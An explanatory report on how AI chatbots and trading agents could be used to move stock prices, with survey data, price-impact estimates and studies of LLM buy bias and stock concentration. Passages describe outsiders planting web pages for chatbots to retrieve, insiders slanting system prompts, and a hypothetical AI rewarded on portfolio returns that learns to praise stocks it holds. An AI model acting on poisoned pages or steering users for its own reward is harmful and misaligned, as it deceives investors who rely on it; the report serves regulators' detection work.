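# Market manipulation through AI investment advice, and how regulators might detect it

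## How people use AI for investing, and what manipulation through it would mean

Market manipulation is the deliberate distortion of an investment's price, or of what other investors believe about it, usually so that someone can trade at a profit. Many older forms depend on reaching buyers through newsletters, cold calls or message-board rumours. Retail investors, who are individuals investing their own money, now also ask large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Any answer that bears on what a person buys, sells or holds is AI advice, whether or not the law regulates it as advice. If enough people act on similar answers, prices can move, and someone who controls or corrupts the answers could profit.

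In a hypothetical case, a maker of industrial pumps has shares worth $40 million, of which about $200,000 change hands on an ordinary day. A chatbot with millions of users starts recommending the company whenever someone asks about promising small manufacturers. An employee of the operator (the company that runs the chatbot and can change how it answers) bought shares the month before. Over one week, 2,000 users each invest $500. Their purchases total $1 million, as much as the stock's usual trading for a whole week, and the price rises. The employee then sells. Each user had a private conversation and could not see that 1,999 other people were getting the same suggestion, whereas a newsletter tip leaves a text that any subscriber can read.

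### How orders move a price

An investor who presses "buy" sends an order to a broker, the firm that holds the account. The broker passes it to an exchange or to a market maker, a trading firm that stands ready to buy and sell and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. Often no human adviser is involved in the decision. For *Investors in the United States*, Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,861 Americans with investments outside retirement accounts. They found that 62% trade through a website, 46% through a phone app, and about 45% through a particular financial professional, though many in the last group also use a website.

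On an exchange, orders to sell wait in a queue at each price. Suppose the lowest-priced sell orders for the pump company's shares are for 500 at $2.00, 800 at $2.05 and 1,000 at $2.10. Someone who wants 1,500 shares at once buys all the shares offered at $2.00 and $2.05, and 200 at $2.10. This raises the latest price by 5%, from $2.00 to $2.10, without any change in the company's business.

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so "more buyers than sellers" means that more people are in a hurry to buy than to sell. Net order flow measures this imbalance as the value of buy orders minus the value of sell orders over a period, and price impact is the change in price that buying or selling causes. Market makers add to the impact by raising the price when they face a run of buy orders, because they are running out of stock and cannot tell whether the buyers know something they don't. Investors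 who think the company is worth $2.00 reduce the impact, because they will gladly sell at $2.10. A very large company has so many of these willing sellers that 2,000 small purchases barely affect its price, whereas a tiny company may have hardly any. The size of the effect on a given stock has to be estimated, but the exposed stocks are mostly small ones, and only 13% of the investors in Lin and colleagues' survey own microcap or penny stocks, the smallest and cheapest kind.

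### How an LLM produces an investment answer

An LLM writes by predicting what text should come next, a fragment of a word at a time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, where it picks up associations about companies and industries, and then trains it further to give the kind of answers the developer wants. According to Katanich's *Personal finance and AI*, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to offer information on financial decisions and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. ChatGPT may still name specific companies when a user asks for a list of small manufacturers with cheap shares.

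Share prices keep changing after a model's training ends, so many chatbots also search the web when they answer. The pages they retrieve are added to the text the model uses to generate its response. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) says this saves investors the work of searching manually. It also means that anyone who can publish a web page may be able to influence the answer.

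The operator usually gives its instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The prompt can set the tone, rule out topics or tell the model which facts to mention, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, so even with the same system prompt, the same question can bring up the pump company one day and a rival the next.

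Small companies are a weak spot in this process. Gaby Diamant, chief executive of BridgeWise, which sells its own AI investment research, told Katanich that chatbots tend to invent things to please the user when asked about a little-known company. Diamant has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible, because when the training text contains almost nothing about a company, the model may rely mostly on a handful of retrieved pages.

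A slant in one model can also reach people through other companies' products. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studies an assistant offered by Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform. The assistant runs on ChatGPT and Gemini, though its users may never have opened either one.

### How many investors use it

Two 2026 surveys gave very different estimates of how many American investors use AI. In June, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 854 people who invest without a financial adviser, and 14% said they use AI tools, agents or chatbots to learn about investment products or strategies. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 US adults, found that 75% of investors turn to AI with investing questions. Of those users, 86% said they had made an investing decision based on what the AI gave them. SoFi's figures deserve less weight because it sells investment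 accounts and has an interest in the subject, but most of the spread among surveys has more ordinary causes.

Estimates of how many people use AI for investing vary partly because surveys word the question differently. In an Investing.com survey reported by The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire*, 62% of respondents used AI to research stocks or other assets, 34% to generate investment or trading ideas, and 22% to help with portfolio decisions. Among the same respondents, the share falls by almost two thirds between research and portfolio decisions, which are closer to an actual trade. The broker eToro surveyed 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries, and Katanich reports that nearly one in five use AI tools to make or adjust portfolio decisions. *Experts urge caution about using ChatGPT to pick stocks* (Edwards, 2025) reports, from what appears to be the same survey, that 13% use tools like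 ChatGPT or Gemini to choose stocks.

Age matters about as much. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* describes a study by the asset manager Fidelity International that included 1,000 UK retail investors. Overall, 23% used generative AI to support investment decisions, but the share was 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among those over 55. YouGov's American figures also fall with age, from 25% of Generation Z to 4% of baby boomers.

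That explains much of the high figure from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports on a survey of 24 July 2026 that covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Four in five had used AI for help with investing, and about two thirds did so "occasionally or regularly". More relevant to manipulation, 38% believed it was fine to make an investment decision solely on the output of AI. Fewer people may act that way than find it acceptable, and 86% understood that they need to check the sources an AI cites. But 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, when the FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots.

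The bank Lloyds found that 56% of UK adults had used AI in the previous twelve months to help manage their money, as Scottish Financial News' *Over 28 million adults now using AI tools* reported in November 2025. That figure includes help with budgeting and debt, and comes from a sample of about 5,000 people, according to McDougall in the *Financial Times*. Only 37% of the adults who used AI for money management had used it for investment research and recommendations, or about a fifth of all UK adults.

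Using AI for investment information is a recent habit. Lin and colleagues did their fieldwork between July and December 2024, and their report lists eleven sources of investment information, from brokers' research to radio programmes, but not AI. That same year, Blankespoor and colleagues surveyed 2,175 retail investors, recruited through an online survey platform and a brokerage app called Public, and found that 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. Both groups probably lean towards people at ease with technology, as the researchers acknowledge, and 41% of the users used it only rarely. Roughly 15% of the whole sample used it weekly or more. The study also examined about 40,000 questions that Public's customers had asked its chatbot. Most often they wanted something explained, such as a company's profit margins, but they also frequently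 asked it to screen for stocks that met some criterion. Screening carries a greater risk of manipulation because the chatbot supplies the name of the stock.

AI advice affects prices only when people trade on it, and surveys provide little evidence of how much they do. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reports a poll of 1,000 UK adults by the research firm STRAT7, in which users of AI for financial guidance said they had invested about £2,350 each on average. Such answers are self-reported, and as Lin and colleagues warn of their own data, nobody checks them against account statements. A quarter of Lin and colleagues' respondents had not traded in the past year. Baldinger's study provides better evidence because it links investors' questions and the AI's answers to their actual transactions. It found that the assistant shifted money towards index funds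 and away from individual stocks, the opposite of the buying that would pump up one company's shares.

So the surveys about picking stocks or making portfolio decisions, with results between 13% and 23%, are a better guide for a regulator than the headline figures. Even these imply a lot of people. About a third of US adults, roughly 90 million people, hold investments outside retirement accounts. If one in ten of them takes stock ideas from an LLM, that is nine million people, compared with the 2,000 the invented scheme needed.

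### When the AI places the trade

Some investors now let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, trade for them. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own agents to trade through it. The customer puts money into a separate account, and the agent can spend only that money. By default the customer must approve each trade, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, but The Information reports that agents can also carry out a strategy without approval of each trade. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, about one for every 400 Robinhood customers.

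Demand for AI agents that trade on a person's behalf looks limited so far. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports from a November poll that few of those adults would let an AI assistant trade investments or move their savings. But low uptake limits the harm from manipulation less with agents than with chatbots. A person who reads a slanted answer may doubt it, forget it or have no spare cash, and none of this would stop an agent with a funded account and no approval step.

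### Four ways AI advice could move a price

The pump company's shares could rise on AI advice for four different reasons, and an investigator could not tell which from the price chart alone.

The operator, or an employee with access to the AI's training, instructions or choice of sources, may slant its answers towards an investment. The invented example is of this kind. It resembles the older practice of scalping, which is recommending an investment while secretly planning to trade against the recommendation.

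An outsider can also corrupt the chatbot's advice. For example, a shareholder with no inside access to the chatbot puts up a dozen web pages about the pump company's large order book and waits for the model to retrieve them. The operator may not know about the scheme and may be a victim of it.

An AI system might also learn to influence investors without anyone telling it to. Suppose a system answers the public's questions and also manages a portfolio, and its training rewards it for the portfolio's returns. Praising a stock it already holds would raise its reward, so training could strengthen that behaviour even though no person chose it.

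Finally, many investors may get similar advice even though nobody has tampered with anything. The model rates the pump company as cheap, for defensible reasons, and thousands of people who ask much the same question in the same week get much the same answer. Economists call it herding when many investors trade in the same direction at the same time.

An experiment in *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) suggests how AI forecasts can push prices far above an asset's worth with no manipulator present. It put 15 LLMs, some of them well behind today's best, into a simulated market. In each run, six AI agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 rounds. A formula set the price by adding a dividend of 3 to their average forecast, then dividing by 1.05 to allow for 5% interest. The asset is worth 60, and an average forecast of 60 gives a price of 60. If all six agents forecast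 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast that is far too high can still be nearly right if every agent shares it. Some models settled at 60. Others, with no outside news, drove the price above 300 and kept it there for at least three rounds, which was the researchers' definition of a bubble. When the researchers mixed different models in one market, the same set-up could stay calm in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next.

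Advanced models in those mixed markets also adapted to the other agents. When surrounded by agents that followed the trend, they stopped relying on the asset's underlying value and followed the trend too. One of them, Gemini-3-Flash, appeared to reason about what the others would do, which raised its profits and made the price more volatile. This is only a small step towards learned influence, because the agents were rewarded for accurate forecasts, held no shares and never spoke to a human investor. The experiment is a better model of honest herding, though real markets contain people who would sell long before a price reached five times the asset's underlying value.

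Only some of this can be manipulation. Slanting by an insider and corruption by an outsider are the clear candidates, since in both a person sets out to mislead. Honest herding is not manipulation by itself, even if the investors who bought at the top lose just as much. Learned influence is hard to classify as manipulation because the law mostly depends on what a person intended. Some cases also don't fit neatly into these categories. For example, an employee might see from the chatbot's logs that honest answers are about to lead investors to buy a small stock, and buy it first, profiting from the advice without corrupting it. The surveys of use don't help establish whether any of this has already happened, because investors who acted on slanted answers would respond the same way as those who acted on honest ones.

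## Estimating how far AI advice could move a price

Before opening any trading records, a regulator worried about a particular stock can estimate whether AI advice could plausibly have moved its price. The regulator first estimates how much money the advice brings into the stock, then how far that much money would move the price.

### From users to net order flow

Start with the number of people who ask an AI system about investments over some period. Multiply it by the share of them who get a recommendation to buy the stock, then by the share of those who act on it, then by the size of their average purchase. Finally, subtract the value of sales by users who got a recommendation to sell. The result is the net order flow that comes from AI advice:

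net order flow = (users × share advised to buy × share who act × average purchase) − sales by users advised to sell

Suppose a hypothetical stock trades $20 million a day. One day, 500,000 people ask a chatbot about investments, and it recommends buying the stock to 2% of them, or 10,000 people. If 5% of those people each buy $1,000 of the stock, the 500 buyers spend $0.5 million in total.

For a small stock, the sales are usually minor. Retail investors can buy any stock that catches their attention, but as Barber, Huang and colleagues point out in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2021), they can sell only what they already own, unless they sell short, which few do. If another 5,000 users were advised to sell, perhaps 100 of them would hold the stock. If half of those holders sold $1,000 each, the flow would fall by only a tenth.

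The share who act is harder to estimate, and the 5% here is an assumption. It should include only people who bought because of the answer, not those who would have bought anyway. Surveys don't measure this. SoFi found that 86% of users had made an investing decision based on AI, but that covers any decision at any time, while this estimate depends on the chance that one person follows one recommendation. An operator's logs could show the number of users and the share advised to buy, and brokers' records could show the purchases, but few organisations hold both.

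### From net order flow to a price change

The classic model of price impact comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. It has an insider who knows what a share is worth, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and competing market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the total of everyone's orders. A surplus of buying might come from the insider, so they raise the price, and because they cannot tell whose orders they are filling, every extra dollar of buying raises it by the same amount:

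price change = λ × net order flow

The slope λ (lambda) is steeper when the insider might know more, and shallower when there is more random (noise) trading to conceal the insider's orders. In the one-round version of the model, λ equals the uncertainty about the share's value divided by twice the typical size of the noise trading. *Market Microstructure Invariance* (Kyle, 2023) describes a market's depth as the reciprocal of this price impact. If a chatbot's recommendation contains no real information, the users who follow it are noise traders in this model, but their buying still raises the price.

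In Kyle's model, ten times the buying moves the price ten times as far. Measurements of large orders show a weaker response, which researchers summarise in the square-root rule:

price change ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(net order flow ÷ daily trading volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of the stock's price change in a day. Y is a multiplier that researchers estimate from data, and it is usually a little below 1. Setting Y to 1 gives a quick estimate that is probably a little too high.

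Suppose the invented stock has a daily volatility of 4%. A flow of $0.5 million is 2.5% of its daily volume. The square root of 0.025 is about 0.16, and multiplying by 4% gives an estimated move of about 0.6%. If 20% of users get the recommendation instead of 2%, the flow rises to $5 million, a quarter of daily volume, and the estimated move is 2%. If the move grew in proportion to the flow, it would be more than 6%. For a giant company's stock that trades $20 billion a day with a volatility of 2%, the same $5 million gives an estimated move of about 0.03%.

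The most thorough test of the rule is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. For each heavily traded stock, they estimated the power to which order size must be raised to predict the price change. A power of 1 would match Kyle's straight line, and 0.5 would be an exact square root. Across 2,299 measurements the average was 0.489, and the results varied between stocks by little more than chance would produce. The multiplier Y averaged 0.84. The sample included only stocks with more than 100,000 large orders, so the test provides little evidence about tiny companies.

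*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found the same pattern in Apple's shares, using public data that do not identify the traders. A square root fitted the average price changes far better than a straight line, though the study had only four averages, one for each group of order sizes. The multiplier was 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for how the study pieced orders together. With multipliers between 0.34 and 0.84, the 0.6% estimate falls to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

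Nobody has settled why the rule holds. Bonart, in *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), derives it from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable. The derivation assumes that the average price change caused by a large order is about the same size as the random fluctuation its trades create. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that the two can be completely different. In an ordinary random walk, the typical fluctuation keeps growing while the average change stays at zero. A regulator who uses the rule is therefore relying on something well tested, but without an agreed theory of when it should fail.

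### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time, with Y set to 1.

| Change to the $20 million example | Net order flow | Estimated move |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million | 0.6% |
| 20% of users advised to buy, up from 2% | $5 million | 2.0% |
| 1% of those act, down from 5% | $0.1 million | 0.3% |
| Average purchase of $5,000, up from $1,000 | $2.5 million | 1.4% |
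| Stock trades $2 million a day, down from $20 million | $0.5 million | 2.0% |

The estimate of total buying is the product of four numbers, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the estimated price move by a factor of about three. Some of the numbers are likely to be further off than others. A regulator can probably guess the average purchase to within a factor of five. The share of users advised to buy an obscure company could be one in 10,000 when the answers are honest, and one in five when somebody has slanted them. That 2,000-fold range is enough to change the estimated move by a factor of about 45. This share is also the number a manipulator would try to raise, and it depends on how often the answers name the same companies across different users and different models.

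The choice of stock matters even more. Moving the $5 million from the $20 million stock to the $20 billion one cut the effect by a factor of more than 60. Volatility is outside the square root, so doubling it doubles the estimate.

### Applying the rule to a crowd

Researchers measured the square-root rule on metaorders, which are large orders that a single institution, such as a pension fund, splits into small pieces and trades over minutes or hours. Applying the rule to 500 strangers with $1,000 each is an extrapolation.

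The estimate depends heavily on how the strangers' purchases add up. If each $1,000 purchase moved the price in proportion to the square root of its own size, it would add about 0.03%, and 500 of them would add 14%. If together they move the price as a single $0.5 million order would, the total is 0.6%.

Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, tested how orders combine, using 7.7 million institutional metaorders in US stocks from 2007 to 2010. When several institutions traded the same stock on the same day, the best way to predict the price impact was to add up their orders, buys minus sells, and then take the square root. The number of investors behind the net flow made no difference. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, reached a similar result with the Tokyo data. They scrambled the traders' identities to build artificial metaorders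 from different traders' orders, and found that these followed the same rule as real ones. Both studies support the 0.6% answer over the 14% one.

Neither study isolated small private investors, whose effect on prices may be weaker or stronger. It may be weaker because a market maker who recognises their orders as uninformed has less reason to raise the price. But their buying could also be more concentrated. Institutions space out their orders to conceal their trading, whereas private investors who read the same recommendation overnight may all buy when the market opens.

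The rule also has a limited range. Bucci and colleagues found that it worked reasonably well for flows between 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. The $0.5 million flow, at 2.5%, is inside that range. The $5 million flow into the same stock, at 25%, is above it, where the measured impact flattened out or even fell, probably because institutions tend to buy more when the price is dropping. In the giant stock, $5 million is only 0.025% of volume, which is below the range, where the relationship looked closer to a straight line and the data were very noisy. The pump company in the opening example, which is the kind most likely to be targeted, is far above the range because its $1 million of purchases came to five times a normal day's trading. The rule would predict a rise of about 2.2 times the stock's daily volatility, but these studies don't support using it for flows that large.

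Even inside the range, the rule predicts an average over many similar days. The institutional orders in Bucci and colleagues' data, about 5% of all trading, explained only about 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes. The chatbot's effect also depends on how much others are buying. If other buyers are already adding $2 million of net buying to the $20 million stock, the chatbot's $0.5 million raises the estimated move from 1.26% to 1.41%. That increase of 0.15 percentage points is about a quarter of the estimated move from the chatbot's buying alone.

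### What enlarges or shrinks the effect

Thin trading enlarges the effect, as the last row of the table shows, and small stocks also tend to be more volatile.

Options can multiply the share purchases that result from advice. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until some date. Suppose a share costs $20 and a two-week option to buy it at $20 costs $1. Someone who follows the advice with $1,000 can buy options on 1,000 shares. The dealer who sold them will lose money if the price rises, and might buy about 500 shares as protection. The $1,000 spent on options then leads to $10,000 of share purchases, and the dealer has to buy more if the price climbs. The dealer sells the shares if the price falls or the options expire, so the boost may not last. A dealer who already holds offsetting positions needs to buy less, and many of the smallest companies have no traded options.

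Automated execution raises the share of users who act on the advice. If 2% of Robinhood's roughly 70,000 AI-agent accounts each put $1,000 into the $20 million stock without waiting for approval, the flow would be $1.4 million and the estimated move 1.1%. That is a larger move than the 500,000 chatbot users produced in the starting case. The agents might also all trade within minutes of each other, leaving less time for sellers to appear.

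A rising price can attract buyers who never saw the recommendation. Robinhood's app listed the 20 stocks whose prices had risen or fallen most that day. Barber and colleagues found that a stock in the top 20 was about 5 percentage points more likely to see a surge of new Robinhood owners the next day. The list left out companies worth less than $300 million. Companies just above that cut-off drew more new owners than companies just below it with similar price moves, which shows that the list itself was bringing in buyers.

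Professional investors sell when they think the price has risen too far, which pushes it down. They can sell shares they own or sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Short selling costs money and is risky because the price may keep rising, so it may reduce a price jump without eliminating it.

The manipulator also has to sell, which pushes the price back down. On a 2% rise, someone who holds $200,000 of the stock gains at most $4,000 before costs. That is a poor reward for the risk of prosecution, so regulators have another reason to look first at thinly traded stocks and at options, where a small price move can produce a large percentage gain.

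### Money flowing into the whole market

AI advice could also persuade people to hold more shares in general. The best-known estimate of the effect, from Gabaix and Koijen's *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), is that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the US stock market by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. Most earlier models implied an effect about a hundred times smaller.

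One explanation for large price effects is that many large investors cannot easily sell shares when prices rise. Suppose all shares belong to funds that must keep 80% of their assets in shares. An extra $1 of demand raises the value of the shares by $1. The funds are now $1 richer, so they must buy another 80 cents of shares. That raises the value by another 80 cents, which leads them to buy another 64 cents, and so on. The total rise in value approaches $5.

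Suppose the nine million Americans who might take stock ideas from an LLM each moved $1,000 from bonds into shares. With a multiplier of about five, that $9 billion would add about $45 billion to the total value of shares, a rise of less than 0.1% in a market worth $60 trillion. Switching from one share to another adds no new money to the market, so the shift that Baldinger observed from individual stocks towards index funds would affect this estimate only if the user's total holding of shares changed.

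Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026) argue in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* that the usual methods greatly understate how readily investors respond to prices. Suppose a central bank credibly promises to hold a share's price 1% higher for a year. Investors have no reason to sell on the day of the announcement, because they expect that they can still sell at the higher price later. A researcher who sees that they don't sell might conclude that they ignore prices, but they would sell heavily just before the support ended. If a price change lasts two years on average and investors can trade daily, the standard method can give an estimate of their responsiveness that is 730 times too small.

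This criticism is weaker against the idea that inflows raise prices. Van Binsbergen and colleagues say that a permanent inflow could plausibly have a multiplier of 2 or more even if nothing restricts investors. They reject a single multiplier for all cases because, they say, the effect depends on how long people expect the buying to last. Hahn, He and colleagues re-estimated the market-wide multiplier in *Granular Instrumental Variables* (2026), using a revised version of Gabaix and Koijen's method. They found large differences between groups of investors and concluded that the results "may provide nuanced support" for the original claim.

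Chicago Booth's *Why are financial markets so volatile* describes evidence that doesn't depend on these methods. Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon found that from 1926 to 2020 the US market tended to rise more on days when companies paid out more dividends, as investors put the cash back into shares. With a multiplier anywhere between 2 and 5, AI advice would have to change what a very large number of people do with their savings before it visibly moved the whole market.

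### Public tips that moved prices before AI

There is direct evidence that ordinary people following the same suggestion can move the price of a single stock. Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, recommends stocks on the American television show *Mad Money*. *Market Madness?* (Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams, 2009) studied his first-time buy recommendations from November 2005 to June 2006. The show aired at 6 p.m., after the main market closed, so the study compared each stock's closing price with its opening price the next morning and subtracted the average change for similar companies.

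The stocks Cramer recommended rose by an average of 3.38% overnight, with a 6.69% rise for the smallest fifth by company size and 0.67% for the largest fifth. The timing strongly suggests that the broadcast caused the rise, because after-hours prices rose during the hour the show was on the air and barely moved before it. The rise was also larger when more wealthy households were watching, and smaller when Cramer featured several other stocks in the same episode. Chatbot recommendations spread across many different stocks would likewise have a smaller effect on each stock's price.

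The first showing had an average audience of 213,000. If 5% of those viewers had each bought $1,000 of a stock like the one in the worked example, the square-root rule would predict a rise of 2.9%, close to the observed average. The match is partly luck, since nobody recorded how many viewers bought, but it suggests that the chain of estimates gives answers of the right order of magnitude.

Much of the rise was temporary. The average gain peaked at just over 3% two days after the show and had fallen below 2% by the nineteenth trading day. Where the recommendation was the only news about the company, the gain shrank from 3.8% to 1.1% within 50 trading days. According to the version published in 2012, the overnight returns reversed over the next few months. Short sellers noticed the pattern, and on the day after a recommendation, short sales rose from 2.5 to 4.2 for every 1,000 shares in existence.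 But the cost of borrowing shares rose most for the stocks that had jumped most, which helps explain why short sellers did not remove the whole rise at once.

Barber and colleagues studied buying by a crowd with no single tipster. They used counts of how many Robinhood customers owned each stock between May 2018 and August 2020. Each day, they looked at stocks that had at least 100 owners to begin with and whose ownership was growing, and picked out the 0.5% with the largest percentage increases in owners. This gave 4,884 herding episodes, in which a stock gained an average of 1,100 Robinhood owners in a day.

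On the day of an episode the stock's price rose by 14% on average, but that figure greatly overstates the new owners' effect. Most of the rise had already happened when the market opened, and about a third of the stocks suffered large losses that day, so Robinhood customers were often reacting to an earlier big move. The later fall better indicates how much buying had inflated prices. Over the next 20 trading days the stocks lost 4.7% relative to what the market's movements would predict, and in the 45 most extreme cases, where the number of owners grew by at least 750%, they lost 19.6%. The fall appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion. In 73% of the episodes, retail investors as a whole, including Robinhood's customers, were buying unusually heavily, so the 1,100 new owners may also have been part of a larger crowd.

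## Checking whether AI models recommend the same investments

AI advice can move a price much further when many people get the same answer. Suppose 10,000 shareholders of one company each ask an AI system whether to buy more or sell, and each trades $1,000 on the answer. If every answer is an independent coin flip, the buys and sells nearly cancel. The typical imbalance is the square root of 10,000, or 100 trades, which is about $100,000 of net buying or selling. If all 10,000 get the same answer, the imbalance is $10 million.

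Even weak agreement spoils the cancelling. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's answers, with 0 for unrelated answers and 1 for identical ones, the typical imbalance among N people is:

imbalance = √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

For 10,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01 between their answers, the typical imbalance between buys and sells is about 1,000 trades, ten times the imbalance from independent answers. If each answer is "buy" 55% of the time and "sell" otherwise, buys outnumber sells by about 1,000 even when the answers are independent. The mistakes of thousands of separate human advisers partly cancel, but a popular LLM repeats its mistakes to all its users. If rival LLMs were trained on much the same text, they may make the same mistakes.

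### The balanced-evidence test

An LLM that says "buy" may simply have read good news. To separate a model's own leaning from the news, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six LLMs equally strong arguments on both sides. They chose 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for five years. A separate model invented eight pieces of evidence about each company, half good and half bad, and each piece predicted a price change of exactly 5%. The model under test received equal numbers of both kinds and had to answer "buy" or "sell", with no option to hold. The researchers repeated this ten times per stock, shuffling the order of the evidence. Their score ignores the direction of the answer:

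strength of preference = |buys − sells| ÷ 10

Eight buys and two sells give a score of 0.6, and so do two buys and eight sells, so the score shows how strongly a model favors one side but not which side. A model that chose by coin flip would average about 0.25 rather than 0.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, reused the test with a score that keeps the direction:

bias score = (buys − sells) ÷ (buys + sells)

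The score runs from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). A positive score indicates a buy bias, a tendency to say "buy" more often than "sell" when the evidence is balanced. Park and colleagues tested five models, all free to download, and their scores differed widely. Llama-4-Scout scored +0.62, which means that about 81% of its answers were "buy", and Qwen3-8B scored +0.58. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored +0.10, Gemma-4-12B 0.00 and Mistral-24B −0.03. So not every LLM has a strong buy bias, and Park and colleagues could raise or lower the bias by adjusting a single neuron inside the model. A model that scores zero can still be biased about a particular company, because a model that always bought half the stocks and always sold the other half would also score zero.

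### Sectors, company size and past performance

The table shows how strongly the models in Lee and colleagues' test leaned, on the scale that ignores direction.

| Model | Weakest to strongest of 11 sectors | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama4-Scout | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.41 to 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
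| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 to 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.32 to 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of sector. Llama4-Scout scored higher in its weakest sector than four other models did in their strongest. Energy drew the firmest answers from three models, while technology, utilities and basic materials each came first in one. A high score for energy could mean that the model kept saying "sell". Four of the models had a statistically significant gap between their strongest and weakest sectors, but picking the two extremes out of eleven makes a gap look more significant than it is.

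All six models answered more firmly about the largest companies than about the smallest. Lee and colleagues call this a preference for large companies and attribute it to how much people have written about them, but the scores show only that the answers were firmer. Even the smallest quarter of the companies are in the S&P 500, so the test doesn't cover the tiny companies whose prices are easiest to move.

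Some of the evidence on past performance supported the view that a recent price trend would continue (the momentum view) and some that it would reverse (the contrarian view). Each view supported buying as often as selling. All six models followed the contrarian view more often, by margins ranging from 3 percentage points in Gemini-2.5-flash, which could be chance, to 68 in Qwen3-235B. On its own, this tendency would steady prices, because it means buying after falls and selling after rises.

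A model nearly always changed its answer when all the evidence went against its preference, but it did so far less often when the evidence was mixed, even if most of it was opposed. In one version, the opposing arguments predicted a 15% price move and the supporting ones only 5%, yet most models still reversed less than 60% of the time. So if a preference shared by AI models has led many investors into the same stock, bad news about the company may be slow to drive them out. However, Lee and colleagues warn that models that reason step by step might just compare the percentages, and many of today's models do reason that way.

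### Favourite stocks and AI as an investment

People who want investment advice usually ask a model what to buy, rather than forcing it to make a choice about a company they name. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs with 16,200 requests for recommendations, which varied in budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and market conditions. Each model received every request five times, giving 567,000 responses that covered stocks, funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios.

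The Gini index measures how concentrated a model's recommendations are. It is 0 if the model recommends every product equally and approaches 1 if a few products get nearly everything. For the money that the models allocated to stocks, the index averaged 0.95. Qwen-Plus put 32% of its stock money into Apple, and GPT-4o named Microsoft in about 83% of its stock recommendations. Microsoft was among the top three stocks for all seven models, and Apple was in the top two for six. Instructing the models to be fair or to think step by step lowered the index for recommended amounts by only 0.02 on average.

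Yet when Zhi and colleagues compared the full lists of stocks that any two models had named, the overlap was at most 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Both findings can hold because the overlap measure gives a company that a model named once the same weight as Apple. The models shared a few favourites but differed in the stocks they named less often. Claude-3.5-Sonnet named 2,961 different stocks, while Gemini-1.5-Flash named only 278.

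All seven of those models are old, but newer ones also concentrate on a few stocks. *AI managed household portfolios* reports what ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok chose when asked daily, starting in August 2025, for a portfolio that would beat the market. ChatGPT 5.0 chose about twenty stocks and put 18–20% of the money into the chip designer Nvidia. Gemini typically held only four or five stocks. Semiconductor companies made up 41% of the portfolios on average. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers mainly attribute the choices to media attention, because the chosen companies had nearly ten times as many news articles as the average listed firm.

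These portfolios favoured stocks that had recently risen, the opposite of the contrarian answers in the balanced-evidence test. The task may explain the difference, since a model that has to pick from the whole market may start with companies in the news, many of which have just gone up. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) also found in four studies that LLM advice increased trend chasing and concentration in particular sectors and countries. The models' choice of stocks probably affects prices more than their contrarian answers do, because people ask for investment ideas more often than for a verdict on invented evidence.

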